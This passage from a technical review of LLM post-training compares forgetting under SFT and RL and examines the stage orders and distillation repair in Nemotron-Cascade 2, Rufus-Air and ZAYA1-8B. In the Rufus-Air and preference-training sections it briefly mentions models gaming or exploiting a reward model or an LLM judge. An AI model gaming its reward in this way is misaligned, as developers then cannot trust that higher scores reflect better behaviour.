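The first figure is the $\log(1/p)$ from the discussion of Qwen's rejection sampling, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct answers gives, of all distributions that are always right, the one closest to the model's original distribution. They also prove that RL with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the closest solution the model can represent, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

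In the toy experiment, distance on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, distance explained 71%. (The theorem and the example above use the divergence in the opposite direction from the measure, but that version did nearly as well in the toy experiment, at 93%.)

Two other tests are more persuasive than the correlations. In the first, SFT on the labels closest to the starting model caused less forgetting than RL. In the second, on the chemistry task, the researchers compared four methods that differed in whether the model wrote its own answers and whether it also learned from wrong ones. Only the source of the answers affected forgetting, and simple training on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. This supports Nvidia's point about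 self-generated data and suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit from SFT on suitable text.

The theory may also explain why RLHF was the exception in Nvidia's pipeline. When the reward is 0 or 1, a prompt stops changing the model once every answer in the group is right, but when a reward model scores the answers, some nearly always beat the group's average, so training keeps moving the model further from its starting point. Nvidia didn't publish the distances needed to test this.

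### Replications and objections from 2026

Later studies mostly agree that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they disagree about why and about how much forgetting remains. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 that had then been trained with RL. Their IFEval scores had dropped too little to be worth repairing with the paper's method.

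In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) again used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and science questions. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task. The RL model still used about 68% of these heads, compared with 52% for the SFT model, and it kept more of its earlier abilities. Yet its KL divergence from the original was larger than the SFT model's. This counts against RL's Razor, but not conclusively, because they measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one and started their RL run from the SFT model.

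A theoretical paper, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), proposes a different mechanism. SFT can cause forgetting even if every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style, which can shift its judgement about content. The proof covers only a very simple model that outputs one token.

Changes in the parameters are weaker evidence. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* that 77.2% of an 8B model's weights were effectively unchanged after RL, compared with 8.1% after SFT. But the SFT run started from the base model and the RL run from the SFT checkpoint, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that this kind of sparsity in weight changes disappeared, with no change in performance, when they stored the weights at higher precision.

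Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the strongest objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images as well as text, on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that were unfamiliar to the model.

| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | Change |
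|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −6.5 |

RL caused about half as much forgetting as SFT, which is still a lot. The average score on eleven benchmarks outside the five tasks also fell, from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT.

Luo and colleagues argue that distance on the new task is the wrong thing to measure, because a model can stay close to its old behaviour there while drifting elsewhere. They prove that the loss in average reward on an old task is at most

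$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length in tokens and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the *old* task's prompts. The guarantee is loose. With a reward between 0 and 1, a limit of 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001, it allows a loss of 0.71. But it does identify the quantity a developer would want to control, and it fits the experience with InstructGPT, where a KL penalty on customers' prompts failed to protect reading comprehension.

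They dismiss the ordinary KL penalty too readily. It reduced forgetting by four points in their own 4B experiment, though the benefit was inconsistent across model sizes. Their alternative discourages changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, and it cut forgetting to 2.4 points without storing any old data.

### A dip that looks like forgetting

The case against SFT has a weakness too, since many experiments stop early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Training lasted 640 steps, or eight passes through the data. The scores below are averages over three runs.

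| Step | AIME 2024 | IFEval | Average length on IFEval (tokens) | LiveCodeBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 64.2 | 3,700 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 | 15.5 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 45.4 | 14,000 | 38.6 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 58.2 | 8,900 | 42.0 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 6,900 | 48.2 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 4,200 | 53.3 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 3,800 | 54.5 |

By step 640, the model followed instructions better than at the start, although all the training was on mathematics. At step 20, a team would have seen mathematics improving while instruction-following collapsed, and might well have concluded that SFT had destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions.

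The answer lengths suggest that the model learned to write long chains of thought before it learned to finish them. At step 20 its answers averaged 28,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many were probably cut off before the part that IFEval scores.

Short training runs can end during this dip. IFEval was 54.3 after one pass through the data and 41.6 after two passes at a lower learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their SFT models for only one or two passes, and the answers in their mathematics data came from DeepSeek-R1, so part of the forgetting they saw after training on mathematics may have been temporary. The dip can't explain the forgetting in their toy experiment, which they ran to convergence.

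Recovery isn't guaranteed, however. With the same mathematics data, IFEval fell from 55.2 to 42.3 for Granite-4.1-8B and from 51.1 to 46.9 for InternLM2.5-20B. The 14B result also doesn't show that SFT preserves the skills of a finished assistant, because Ren and colleagues started from base models. In a separate comparison with GRPO, using the same prompts and number of updates, they found that SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, with mixed results on general ones. They didn't match total compute.

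The drop in IFEval scores during Nvidia's RLHF stage seems different from this kind of dip. It came after about 800 steps, in all three models, while answers were getting shorter. A new reward reversed it, and there is no sign that more RLHF would have done the same.

### What the claim depends on

The evidence best supports a limited version of Nvidia's claim: an RL stage does little damage when the model trains on its own current outputs and the new reward doesn't penalise what an earlier stage taught. Neither condition is enough alone. Nvidia's RLHF stage was strictly on-policy and still lowered the model's IFEval score by up to 21 points.

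How much the model already knows probably matters too. Nvidia's SFT had covered all five domains before RL began, so each RL stage mostly strengthened existing skills. Luo and colleagues chose tasks that were unfamiliar to their model, and RL caused a lot of forgetting. A developer who uses RL to teach a new skill should expect results closer to theirs.

The claim also covers only what the benchmarks measure, and Nvidia's stage table has no measure of harmlessness. Nvidia's order of stages won't necessarily work for other models. Nemotron-Cascade 2, the successor to Nemotron-Cascade, changed the order and added a step to recover lost performance.

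## Nemotron-Cascade 2: choosing the order and repairing losses

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Nemotron-Cascade. Nvidia released the new model in March 2026, three months after the first. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It earned a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

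Nvidia still trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 mostly one domain at a time. But as it added more kinds of task, scores in different domains fluctuated noticeably during training, and a good order reduced forgetting without eliminating it. Nvidia's rule is to choose the order that minimises the harm that training on one domain does to performance in others, while training the most important domains thoroughly. Yang and colleagues don't consider any order best for every model, because the effects depend on how the model behaves when each stage begins.

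### The new sequence

| Stage | Training material | Source of the signal | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | More than 25 million examples from all domains | Given answers | 33,000 |
| Instruction-following RL | Requests with constraints, such as a word limit | Program | 180 |
| Multi-domain RL | 55% science multiple choice, 30% tool calls, 15% structured output | Automatic checks | 70 |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts from mathematics, RLHF and the two previous stages | Three saved checkpoints | 52 |
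| RLHF | Conversation and safety prompts | Reward model that reasons before it scores | About 30 |
| Long-context RL | Questions about long documents | Another language model | 30 |
| Code RL | 3,500 hard programming problems | Tests | 22 |
| Software-engineering RL | Bug repairs | Another language model, then tests | 40–50 for the first part |

These RL stages are much shorter than those for the first unified model. Instruction-following RL fell from about 3,000 steps to 180, and RLHF from about 800 to about 30. A shorter stage leaves less opportunity for damage to other abilities. Mathematics no longer has its own RL stage, probably because the SFT model was already strong at it.

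The SFT data contains only about 4,000 safety examples. RLHF adds a synthetic safety set, but none of the benchmarks in Nvidia's main results measures harmlessness.

### Why instruction-following moved to the front

The first Nemotron-Cascade ran RLHF before instruction-following RL, which then repaired the damage RLHF had done. Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse order in that project and got much worse results.

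Nemotron-Cascade 2 reverses its predecessor's order and runs instruction-following RL before RLHF, because the new version of RLHF has a negligible effect on instruction-following. Instruction-following RL can still lower preference scores. Both models' orders fit the rule that the stage that does less damage to the other's skill should run last, since the final model keeps whatever damage the last stage did. The rule is only a rough guide, because a point on IFEval isn't worth the same as a point on ArenaHard, and a stage may also learn better from one starting checkpoint than from another.

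The scores on IFBench, the broader test of instruction-following, are consistent with Nvidia's account. Nvidia reports 83.1% after the instruction-following stage and 82.9% for the finished model, so the six later stages caused almost no lasting loss. RLHF can't be the only reason, because the distillation stage also trained on instruction-following prompts.

The new reward model is one likely reason why RLHF became less harmful. Wang and colleagues had suggested replacing the original reward model with a generative one, which writes out its reasoning. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses a large generative Qwen3 model, which assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers to the same prompt, then scores and ranks them. For every prompt, Nvidia samples 16 answers and compares all 120 pairs. A reward model that reasons about the request is more likely to detect that an otherwise attractive answer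 is too long.

However, Nvidia changed several other things at the same time. It added a KL penalty to RLHF, with a coefficient of 0.03, to preserve abilities in other domains. The coefficient is zero in most of the other stages, and was zero throughout the first Nemotron-Cascade. The new RLHF stage is also far shorter, covering about 3,800 prompts at 128 per step, compared with roughly 100,000 before. Nvidia doesn't report runs that separate the effects of the reward model, the penalty and the length of training.

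Moving instruction-following RL to the front let Nvidia train on the constraint checks alone, because later stages restore answer quality. Nvidia dropped the combined reward it had used for the earlier always-thinking models and did not have to run a reward model. The early stage also produced a checkpoint that was very good at following instructions, which Nvidia then used as a teacher.

### Other interference between domains

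RL with automatically checked rewards often made the model's word choices less varied and its reasoning shorter, which could lower mathematics scores. Wang and colleagues had seen instruction-following RL cause the same side effect in the first Nemotron-Cascade, where the mathematics and code stages sampled answers at a high temperature and restored the variety. Nemotron-Cascade 2 had no mathematics RL stage, so it needed another remedy.

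When Nvidia used both thinking and non-thinking modes in RLHF, as it had for the first unified model, training converged better and some benchmark scores rose slightly. But instruction-following dropped so much that later training couldn't fully restore what the model had learned in the earlier RL stages. Nvidia therefore ran RLHF only in thinking mode.

Mixing domains within a stage helped in one case and hurt in another. In the multi-domain RL stage, training on science questions, tool calls and structured output together caused no drop on any benchmark Nvidia tracked. Scores rose on MMLU-Pro, IFBench and $\tau^2$-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. The three kinds of task also had similar answer lengths and checking times, so none delayed the others.

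In long-context RL, by contrast, adding other domains lowered scores on unrelated tests. Nvidia restricted the stage to long documents and stopped after about 30 steps, because the model's answers began to lengthen rapidly at that point. Yang and colleagues don't explain why mixing domains had opposite effects in the two stages, so another developer would probably have to test each combination.

The first part of software-engineering RL trains the model to repair code it is given, without using tools. This also improved its work as an agent that searches a repository and runs tests, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.8% to 50.8%. The gain is small, though, and the finished model scored 50.2%, even after further training in which it ran tests itself.

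### How on-policy distillation works

To repair losses, Nvidia used on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates an answer and the teacher model calculates the probability it assigns to each token of that answer, given the text before it.

Let $h$ be the prompt together with everything the student has written so far. The student gives the next token $v$ a probability $\pi_\theta(v \mid h)$, and the teacher gives it $q(v \mid h)$. Training reduces the divergence between them:

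$$D(\theta) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h)}{q(v \mid h)}$$

This is called the reverse KL divergence because it averages over tokens that the student would write, not tokens that the teacher would write. With $h$ held fixed, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta D = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h)}{q(v \mid h)} + \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid h)$$

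The second sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the first sum, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which turns the sum into an average over the student's own tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\log q(v \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h)\Big]$$

So the student can reduce the divergence by sampling a token $y_t$ and changing its log-probability in proportion to

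$$a_t = \log q(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

This has the same form as a GRPO update, with $a_t$ in place of the advantage. A developer can therefore reuse existing RL software and change only how it calculates the advantage, as Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Xiaomi and several universities, point out in *MOPD*.

Suppose the student answers the question about the 14:40 train, which arrives at 17:05, with "2 hours 35 minutes". It gave "2" a probability of only 0.2, perhaps because it leaned towards "3", the difference between 17 and 14. The teacher gives "2" a probability of 0.6. The student then gave "35" a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives it 0.05. The signals for these two tokens are

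$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx +1.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.05}{0.5} \approx -2.30$$

Training makes "2" more likely and "35" less likely. GRPO uses a single advantage for the whole answer, so it would make the correct "2" less likely along with the incorrect "35".

This is why the distillation signal is called dense and the usual RL reward sparse. For a 10,000-token answer, GRPO learns from one result, while distillation learns from 10,000 scores, one per token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares RL to learning chess by playing without a coach, where you find out only at the end whether you won. In on-policy distillation, a strong player in effect grades each of your moves. Learning from a teacher's finished answers is more like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

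The signal measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness, so the student can learn the teacher's mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, also notes that a negative signal discourages a token without identifying a better one. For example, discouraging "35" doesn't direct the student to "25". According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, such an update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. If the student gives "45" a probability of 0.45 and "25" a probability of 0.05, the score of "45" rises nine times as much.

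The student will get a strong positive signal for "25" only after it happens to write it. This is probably less of a problem when restoring a lost ability, because a model that could do something a few hundred steps ago is likely to still do it some of the time.

Nvidia used one program to generate answers and another to train the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. To correct for this, Nvidia weighted each token's training signal by the ratio of the two probabilities and ignored tokens whose ratio was below 0.5 or above 2.

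### Choosing the teachers

Nvidia used three teachers, all descended from the same SFT model as the student. For each prompt, only the teacher for the prompt's domain scored the answer.

The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint, saved before RL had shortened the model's reasoning. The preference teacher was a separate copy of that checkpoint, which Nvidia had trained with RLHF. The teacher for instruction-following, tool use and science questions was a checkpoint from the end of the two RL stages the student had just completed.

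Distillation therefore restored a lost ability in mathematics. In human preference, it also taught the student something new, because the student hadn't yet been through RLHF. In the remaining domains, the teacher was the student's own starting point or a closely related model, so the distillation signal was near zero at first. It would grow only if the student began to drift, much like a KL penalty computed on prompts from the domains being protected.

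An experiment in *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this protection is important, because repairing one skill can cause a regression in another that no teacher covers. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and then to act as a shopping assistant, which lowered its search score from 45.2 to 14.6. Repairing the model with only the search checkpoint as a teacher raised the search score to 48.4 but lowered the retail customer service score from 34.0 to 15.8.

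Using related checkpoints also makes training more stable. Ma and colleagues tested this by distilling from several teachers into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When they replaced the mathematics teacher with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model of separate origin, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below the 54.5% it had started with. At the start of training, the average divergence per token between student and teacher was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the related one. A teacher's own test scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it will teach. Song and Zheng add that a teacher can become unreliable when judging text that contains mistakes it wouldn't have made.

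### How quickly distillation worked

Yang and colleagues compared distillation with RL from the same starting checkpoint. With training only on mathematics prompts, GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 91.0 after 25 steps. Distillation reached 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. This implies the RL stages before distillation had lowered the model's mathematics score by about two points.

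The recovery is probably real, but the advantage over GRPO is less certain. If Nvidia sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 questions, as it did in its main AIME tests, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most about 0.9 points. The 2.1-point recovery is more than twice that, while the 1.0-point lead over GRPO is about the same size.

The advantage was clearer on ArenaHard v2, a newer version of the preference test.

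| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation did better than either RLHF checkpoint on hard prompts and about as well as the longer RLHF run on creative writing, with a third as many steps as that run. It also generated only four answers per prompt at each step, while the pipeline's RLHF stage generated 16. If the RLHF comparison used the same settings as that stage, its 160 steps required about 328,000 answers, compared with about 27,000 for distillation.

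That comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the teacher. The mathematics teacher required no extra training because Nvidia already had the SFT checkpoint, but someone had to run RLHF to produce the preference teacher. Distillation transferred the result of that RLHF run quickly but still depended on it. Yang and colleagues don't give the preference teacher's scores, so it is unclear whether the student matched or surpassed it.

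The finished model scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing. Preference scores therefore kept rising after distillation, most likely during the RLHF stage that followed.

### Whether the repair step was necessary

Nvidia doesn't report a run of the full pipeline without distillation, so its results don't show how much the repair step contributed to the finished model. The comparisons with GRPO and RLHF show that distillation improves one domain quickly, but not whether the improvement would have lasted through the four later stages, or whether those stages would have repaired the losses without distillation.

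The second possibility is realistic. In the *ACLArena* experiment, instruction-following RL came after the shopping stage and raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5, although it contained no search training. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, later stages without distillation also recovered most of the reasoning performance lost during instruction-following RL.

Nvidia also didn't publish a table of scores after each stage, though it had for the first model. The nearest comparison is with Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has the same base model but different post-training. Nemotron-Cascade 2 beats it on nearly every benchmark, including AIME 2025 (92.4 against 89.1) and IFBench (82.9 against 71.5). But the SFT data and the RL stages differ as well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation or of the new order. Outsiders can't easily measure the scores after each stage themselves,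 because Yang and colleagues list the finished model and the SFT and RL data among their releases, but no intermediate checkpoints.

Other experiments give better evidence that the repair itself works. After four stages of training in mathematics, search, shopping and instruction-following, *ACLArena* distilled the checkpoint from the end of each stage into the final model.

| Test | Just after its own stage | After all four stages | After distillation |
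|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 25.8 | 10.2 | 21.3 |
| Natural Questions (search) | 45.2 | 33.5 | 45.2 |
| $\tau^3$-Retail (customer service) | 34.0 | 29.6 | 27.7 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

Distillation fully restored search performance and recovered about 70% of the loss in mathematics. It didn't help customer service, where performance dropped a further 1.9 points, close to the variation between runs.

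Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, found a similar benefit in a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. After training on five domains in sequence, the model scored 6.2 points below one trained on all five together. A final round of distillation from the saved checkpoints closed 5.9 points of that gap, but it usually lowered the score on the newest domain.

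A team could also avoid the sequence of RL stages altogether. Ma and colleagues trained separate specialists in instruction-following, mathematics and software engineering, then distilled all three into one student. They compared this with training the three domains one after another, and with mixing them in a single RL run. Their measure is the share of each specialist's improvement over the SFT model that the final model achieved:

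$$\frac{s_{\text{final}} - s_{\text{SFT}}}{s_{\text{specialist}} - s_{\text{SFT}}}$$

Averaged over the three domains, distillation achieved 94%, mixed RL 88% and sequential RL 78%. The sequential model did worst in mathematics, at 57%, and its mathematics scores declined during the software-engineering stage that followed. This is evidence against relying on sequential RL alone, but the researchers tried only one order and didn't add a repair step.

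Nvidia runs RLHF, long-context RL, code RL and software-engineering RL after distillation, the repair step, so any damage these stages do stays in the finished model unless a later stage happens to reverse it. Some other developers distil at the end of the pipeline instead.

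## Rufus-Air and ZAYA1: preference training at the end

Nemotron-Cascade 2 runs three more stages after RLHF, but two other 2026 pipelines leave training for open-ended quality until the end. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Amazon post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, May 2026) describes a much smaller reasoning model from the company Zyphra.

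### Rufus-Air's eight stages

Each stage of Rufus-Air continues from the checkpoint that the previous one produced.

| Stage | Training material | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 million examples from 17 public datasets | Given answers |
| Reasoning RL | Mathematics, science questions and puzzles | Programs |
| Coding RL | 29,405 programming problems | Tests |
| Instruction-following RL | 14,000 requests with constraints, 13,000 conversations | Programs and another language model |
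| General agent | About 2,000 tasks in simulated software services | Program that checks the outcome |
| Coding agent | About 4,000 command-line and software tasks | Tests |
| Search agent | About 2,200 questions that need web research | Another language model |
| RLHF | 75,815 conversation prompts | Open reward model |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages from basic skills to advanced ones, and from rewards that are hard to exploit to ones that are easy to exploit. Instruction-following RL comes early even though a language model judges part of it, because the team reasoned that the model already followed instructions fairly well and so had little room to game the judge. This stage also produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint rather than the SFT checkpoint, probably because satisfying a complicated request requires reasoning about it first.

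Putting RLHF last ensures that no other stage starts from a model that a flawed reward has already distorted. The team argues that this order shortens the time for which training optimises an exploitable reward, but position alone can't do that, since RLHF lasted 29 iterations and would have been just as long earlier. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the order doesn't protect earlier gains.

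### Counting examples and counting tokens

The makeup of Rufus-Air's SFT mixture is very different when measured in tokens rather than examples. The token counts below include only the text the model learns to write, not user messages or tool output.

| Category | Share of examples | Share of tokens | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| Conversation | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,100 |
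| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Mathematics | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agent | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,700 |

Mathematics and coding agents supply 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens. SFT here averages the loss over tokens, so a category with $n_c$ examples of average length $\bar T_c$ has the weight

$$w_c = \frac{n_c\,\bar T_c}{\sum_k n_k\,\bar T_k}$$

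This weight is the share of tokens, so one coding-agent example counts as much as nine general-agent examples. If training averaged the loss within each example first, every example would count equally and the weight would be the share of examples.

The number of examples still matters because it better indicates how many different situations the model encounters. A single 10,000-token proof has a lot of weight but teaches the model about only one problem. However, if a developer reserves 18% of the examples for conversation to protect it, only 12% of the training signal comes from conversation. The gap was wider in DeepSeek-R1's mixture, where general data made up 22% of the examples and 6% of the tokens.

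Amazon trained for three passes through this data. Test scores levelled off during the first pass, while the training loss kept dropping each time the data repeated. The team started RL from a checkpoint partway through the second pass.

### What rose and what fell

The table combines the results Chang and colleagues report for each stage. Many scores are missing because they tested each checkpoint mainly on the skills its stage was meant to improve.

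| Benchmark | SFT | Reasoning | Coding | Instructions | General agent | Coding agent | Search agent | RLHF | Final minus best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 68.2 | 73.5 | 67.9 | 73.4 | 76.4 | – | – | 75.6 | −0.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 | – | – | – | 88.3 | −2.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.0 | 87.4 | – | 87.1 | 87.6 | 87.4 | – | 86.7 | −3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | – | 68.6 | 75.9 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 75.6 | – | 76.4 | – |
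| IFEval | 88.3 | – | 90.5 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.7 | – | 95.4 | −0.8 |
| IFBench | 57.8 | – | 63.8 | 77.8 | – | – | – | 76.9 | −0.9 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | – | – | 31.1 | 55.8 | – | – | – | 65.8 | +10.0 |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | – | – | – | 35.0 | 42.8 | – | – | 45.3 | +2.5 |
| $\tau^2$-Retail (customer service) | – | – | – | 74.0 | 83.8 | – | – | 85.3 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | – | – | – | – | 38.8 | 40.2 | – | 42.7 | +2.5 |
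| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | – | – | 65.6 | 67.8 | – | 65.6 | −2.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | – | – | – | – | – | 34.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 | −0.1 |
| Seal-0 (conflicting search results) | – | – | – | – | – | 48.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 | −2.6 |
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | – | – | – | – | – | 47.7 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | – | – | – | – | – | – | 83.1 | 89.1 | +6.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | – | – | – | – | – | – | 38.6 | 53.0 | +14.4 |

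The largest drop came during coding RL, when GPQA fell by 5.6 points, erasing the gain from reasoning RL. The team did nothing specific to fix this, and the score recovered during instruction-following RL. The size of the recovery is unclear because two measurements of the resulting checkpoint gave 71.1 and 73.4. Similar measurement error could explain part of the drop.

Both AIME scores fell by just under three points in reasoning RL. The team had tuned that stage to raise GPQA and used AIME only as a guardrail, so it accepted the loss as noise. Repeated tests of the SFT checkpoint on AIME 2025 had differed by 4.6 points, which supports that decision. But all nine later AIME scores in the table are below the SFT scores. Either a small loss persisted or the SFT scores were high by chance.

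The LiveCodeBench score of 75.9 comes from a separate evaluation with different settings, so the apparent 4.7-point drop in instruction-following RL may not be a real regression. The settings for $\tau^2$-Retail also changed before the final test. In the coding-agent stage, IFEval fell by 0.5 points and AIME 2026 by 0.2, and the team reasonably ignored both drops.

The SWE-bench Verified score rose 2.2 points in the coding-agent stage but had lost that gain by the end. Chang and colleagues can't say whether the search stage or RLHF was responsible, because they didn't run the test between the two. They are equally cautious about the 2.6-point drop on Seal-0, but RLHF was the only stage between those two scores, so it caused the drop if the drop is real. The other two search benchmarks barely changed, so the drop is at least as likely to be due to chance.

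### Choosing prompts for RLHF

By the time RLHF began, Rufus-Air's answers had grown longer without becoming more useful, and the team had not explicitly checked them for harmful or incoherent content at any earlier stage. For RLHF, the team used an open reward model with a penalty for long answers. They tried several sets of prompts, some of which made the model worse.

Training on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, noticeably weakened coding and instruction-following. The team then removed prompts whose stored answers were empty or otherwise defective, and used the rest in the final run. With HelpSteer3, a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. Instruction-following and agent prompts were also unsuitable, because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether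 an answer met complicated constraints.

The final run caused little measurable regression. In the team's own tests during this stage, IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. Chang and colleagues report no harmlessness benchmark, although harmless answers were one of the aims.

Rufus-Air's creative writing score rose by 14.4 points but remained below the 60.3 of GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's post-trained version of the same base model. The team didn't test creative writing before the search stage's checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the agent stages had made the model worse at creative writing or it had never been good at it.

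### ZAYA1-8B's last stage

ZAYA1-8B has about 8 billion parameters and uses fewer than 1 billion for each token. Its four RL stages follow SFT:

| RL stage | Steps | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning warm-up | 232 | Mathematics and puzzles |
| Adaptive puzzles | 400 | 400 problem generators that adjust their difficulty to the model |
| Mathematics and code | 848 | Competition problems and related coding tasks |
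| Behavioural RL | 384 | Chat, then simple instructions, then hard ones |

The first and third stages also train the model to combine several draft solutions into a better one. Zyphra put reasoning first to get as much ability as possible from rewards that programs can check, before applying rewards for preferences and instruction-following.

Zyphra used its smallest learning rates for behavioural RL, which gives some protection to what the model learned in earlier stages. Behavioural RL begins with 80,000 chat prompts scored by a reward model. In the instruction-following parts, an answer receives the reward model's score only if it passes a check by a program, much as in Nvidia's first cascade. ZAYA1's pipeline ends by training on instruction-following as well as preferences, which could repair any damage from the chat prompts.

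ZAYA1's published code score barely changed, from 65.0% on LiveCodeBench v6 before behavioural RL to 64.8% after it, though the sampling settings may have differed. The published mathematics scores don't allow a before-and-after comparison, because the earlier checkpoint was tested on the 2025 competitions (88.3% on AIME) and the finished model on the 2026 competitions (89.1%). The headline results, in which the model combines many drafts, also come from the earlier checkpoint. Washbourne and colleagues expected the last stage to affect chat and style rather than mathematics, but they published no test of that.

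Scores on all eleven benchmarks improved over the whole RL sequence, including gains of 20.8 points on AIME 2026 and 19.0 on IFEval. However, Zyphra did not publish a table of scores for each stage, which would show any losses along the way.

### Whether preferences belong last

Later stages can weaken the effects of preference training. In R1's pipeline, reasoning RL lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.8 points, and Nvidia's instruction-following RL lowered it by 2 to 4. Doing preference training last avoids this. It also means that if users dislike the model's tone, the developer can go back one checkpoint and repeat only that stage.

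Open-ended quality also can't be checked exactly, so the model may learn to exploit the reward model. If that happens in the last stage, the developer can discard that stage's checkpoint without losing any other training.

But if preference training comes last, no later stage can correct the regressions it causes. RLHF lowered the IFEval score of Nvidia's first unified model by 20.7 points, and users would have received that model if the pipeline had ended there. The developer also loses any benefit that preference training might have for other stages. In Nvidia's case, it shortened the model's answers and made mathematics training faster. Tülu 3 runs its preference training before RL.

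Amazon's trials suggest that the content of the preference stage matters more than its position. RLHF weakened instruction-following with one set of prompts but not with a cleaned version of that set. Neither Amazon nor Zyphra reports testing the stage in a different position. Chang and colleagues say their order worked but has not been shown to be optimal.

### Trade-offs within one SFT stage

Skills can also compete within a single stage, where order doesn't matter. In *NebulaExp-8B*, the NebulaL0 Post-Training Team (2026) at the Chinese technology company ZTE studied this in a series of SFT experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base. The team compared the results with Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B is not an earlier checkpoint of ZTE's, so a lower score is not strictly a regression.

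One experiment ranked examples by how little the question $q$ helps a model predict the response $r$:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(r \mid q)}{L(r)}$$

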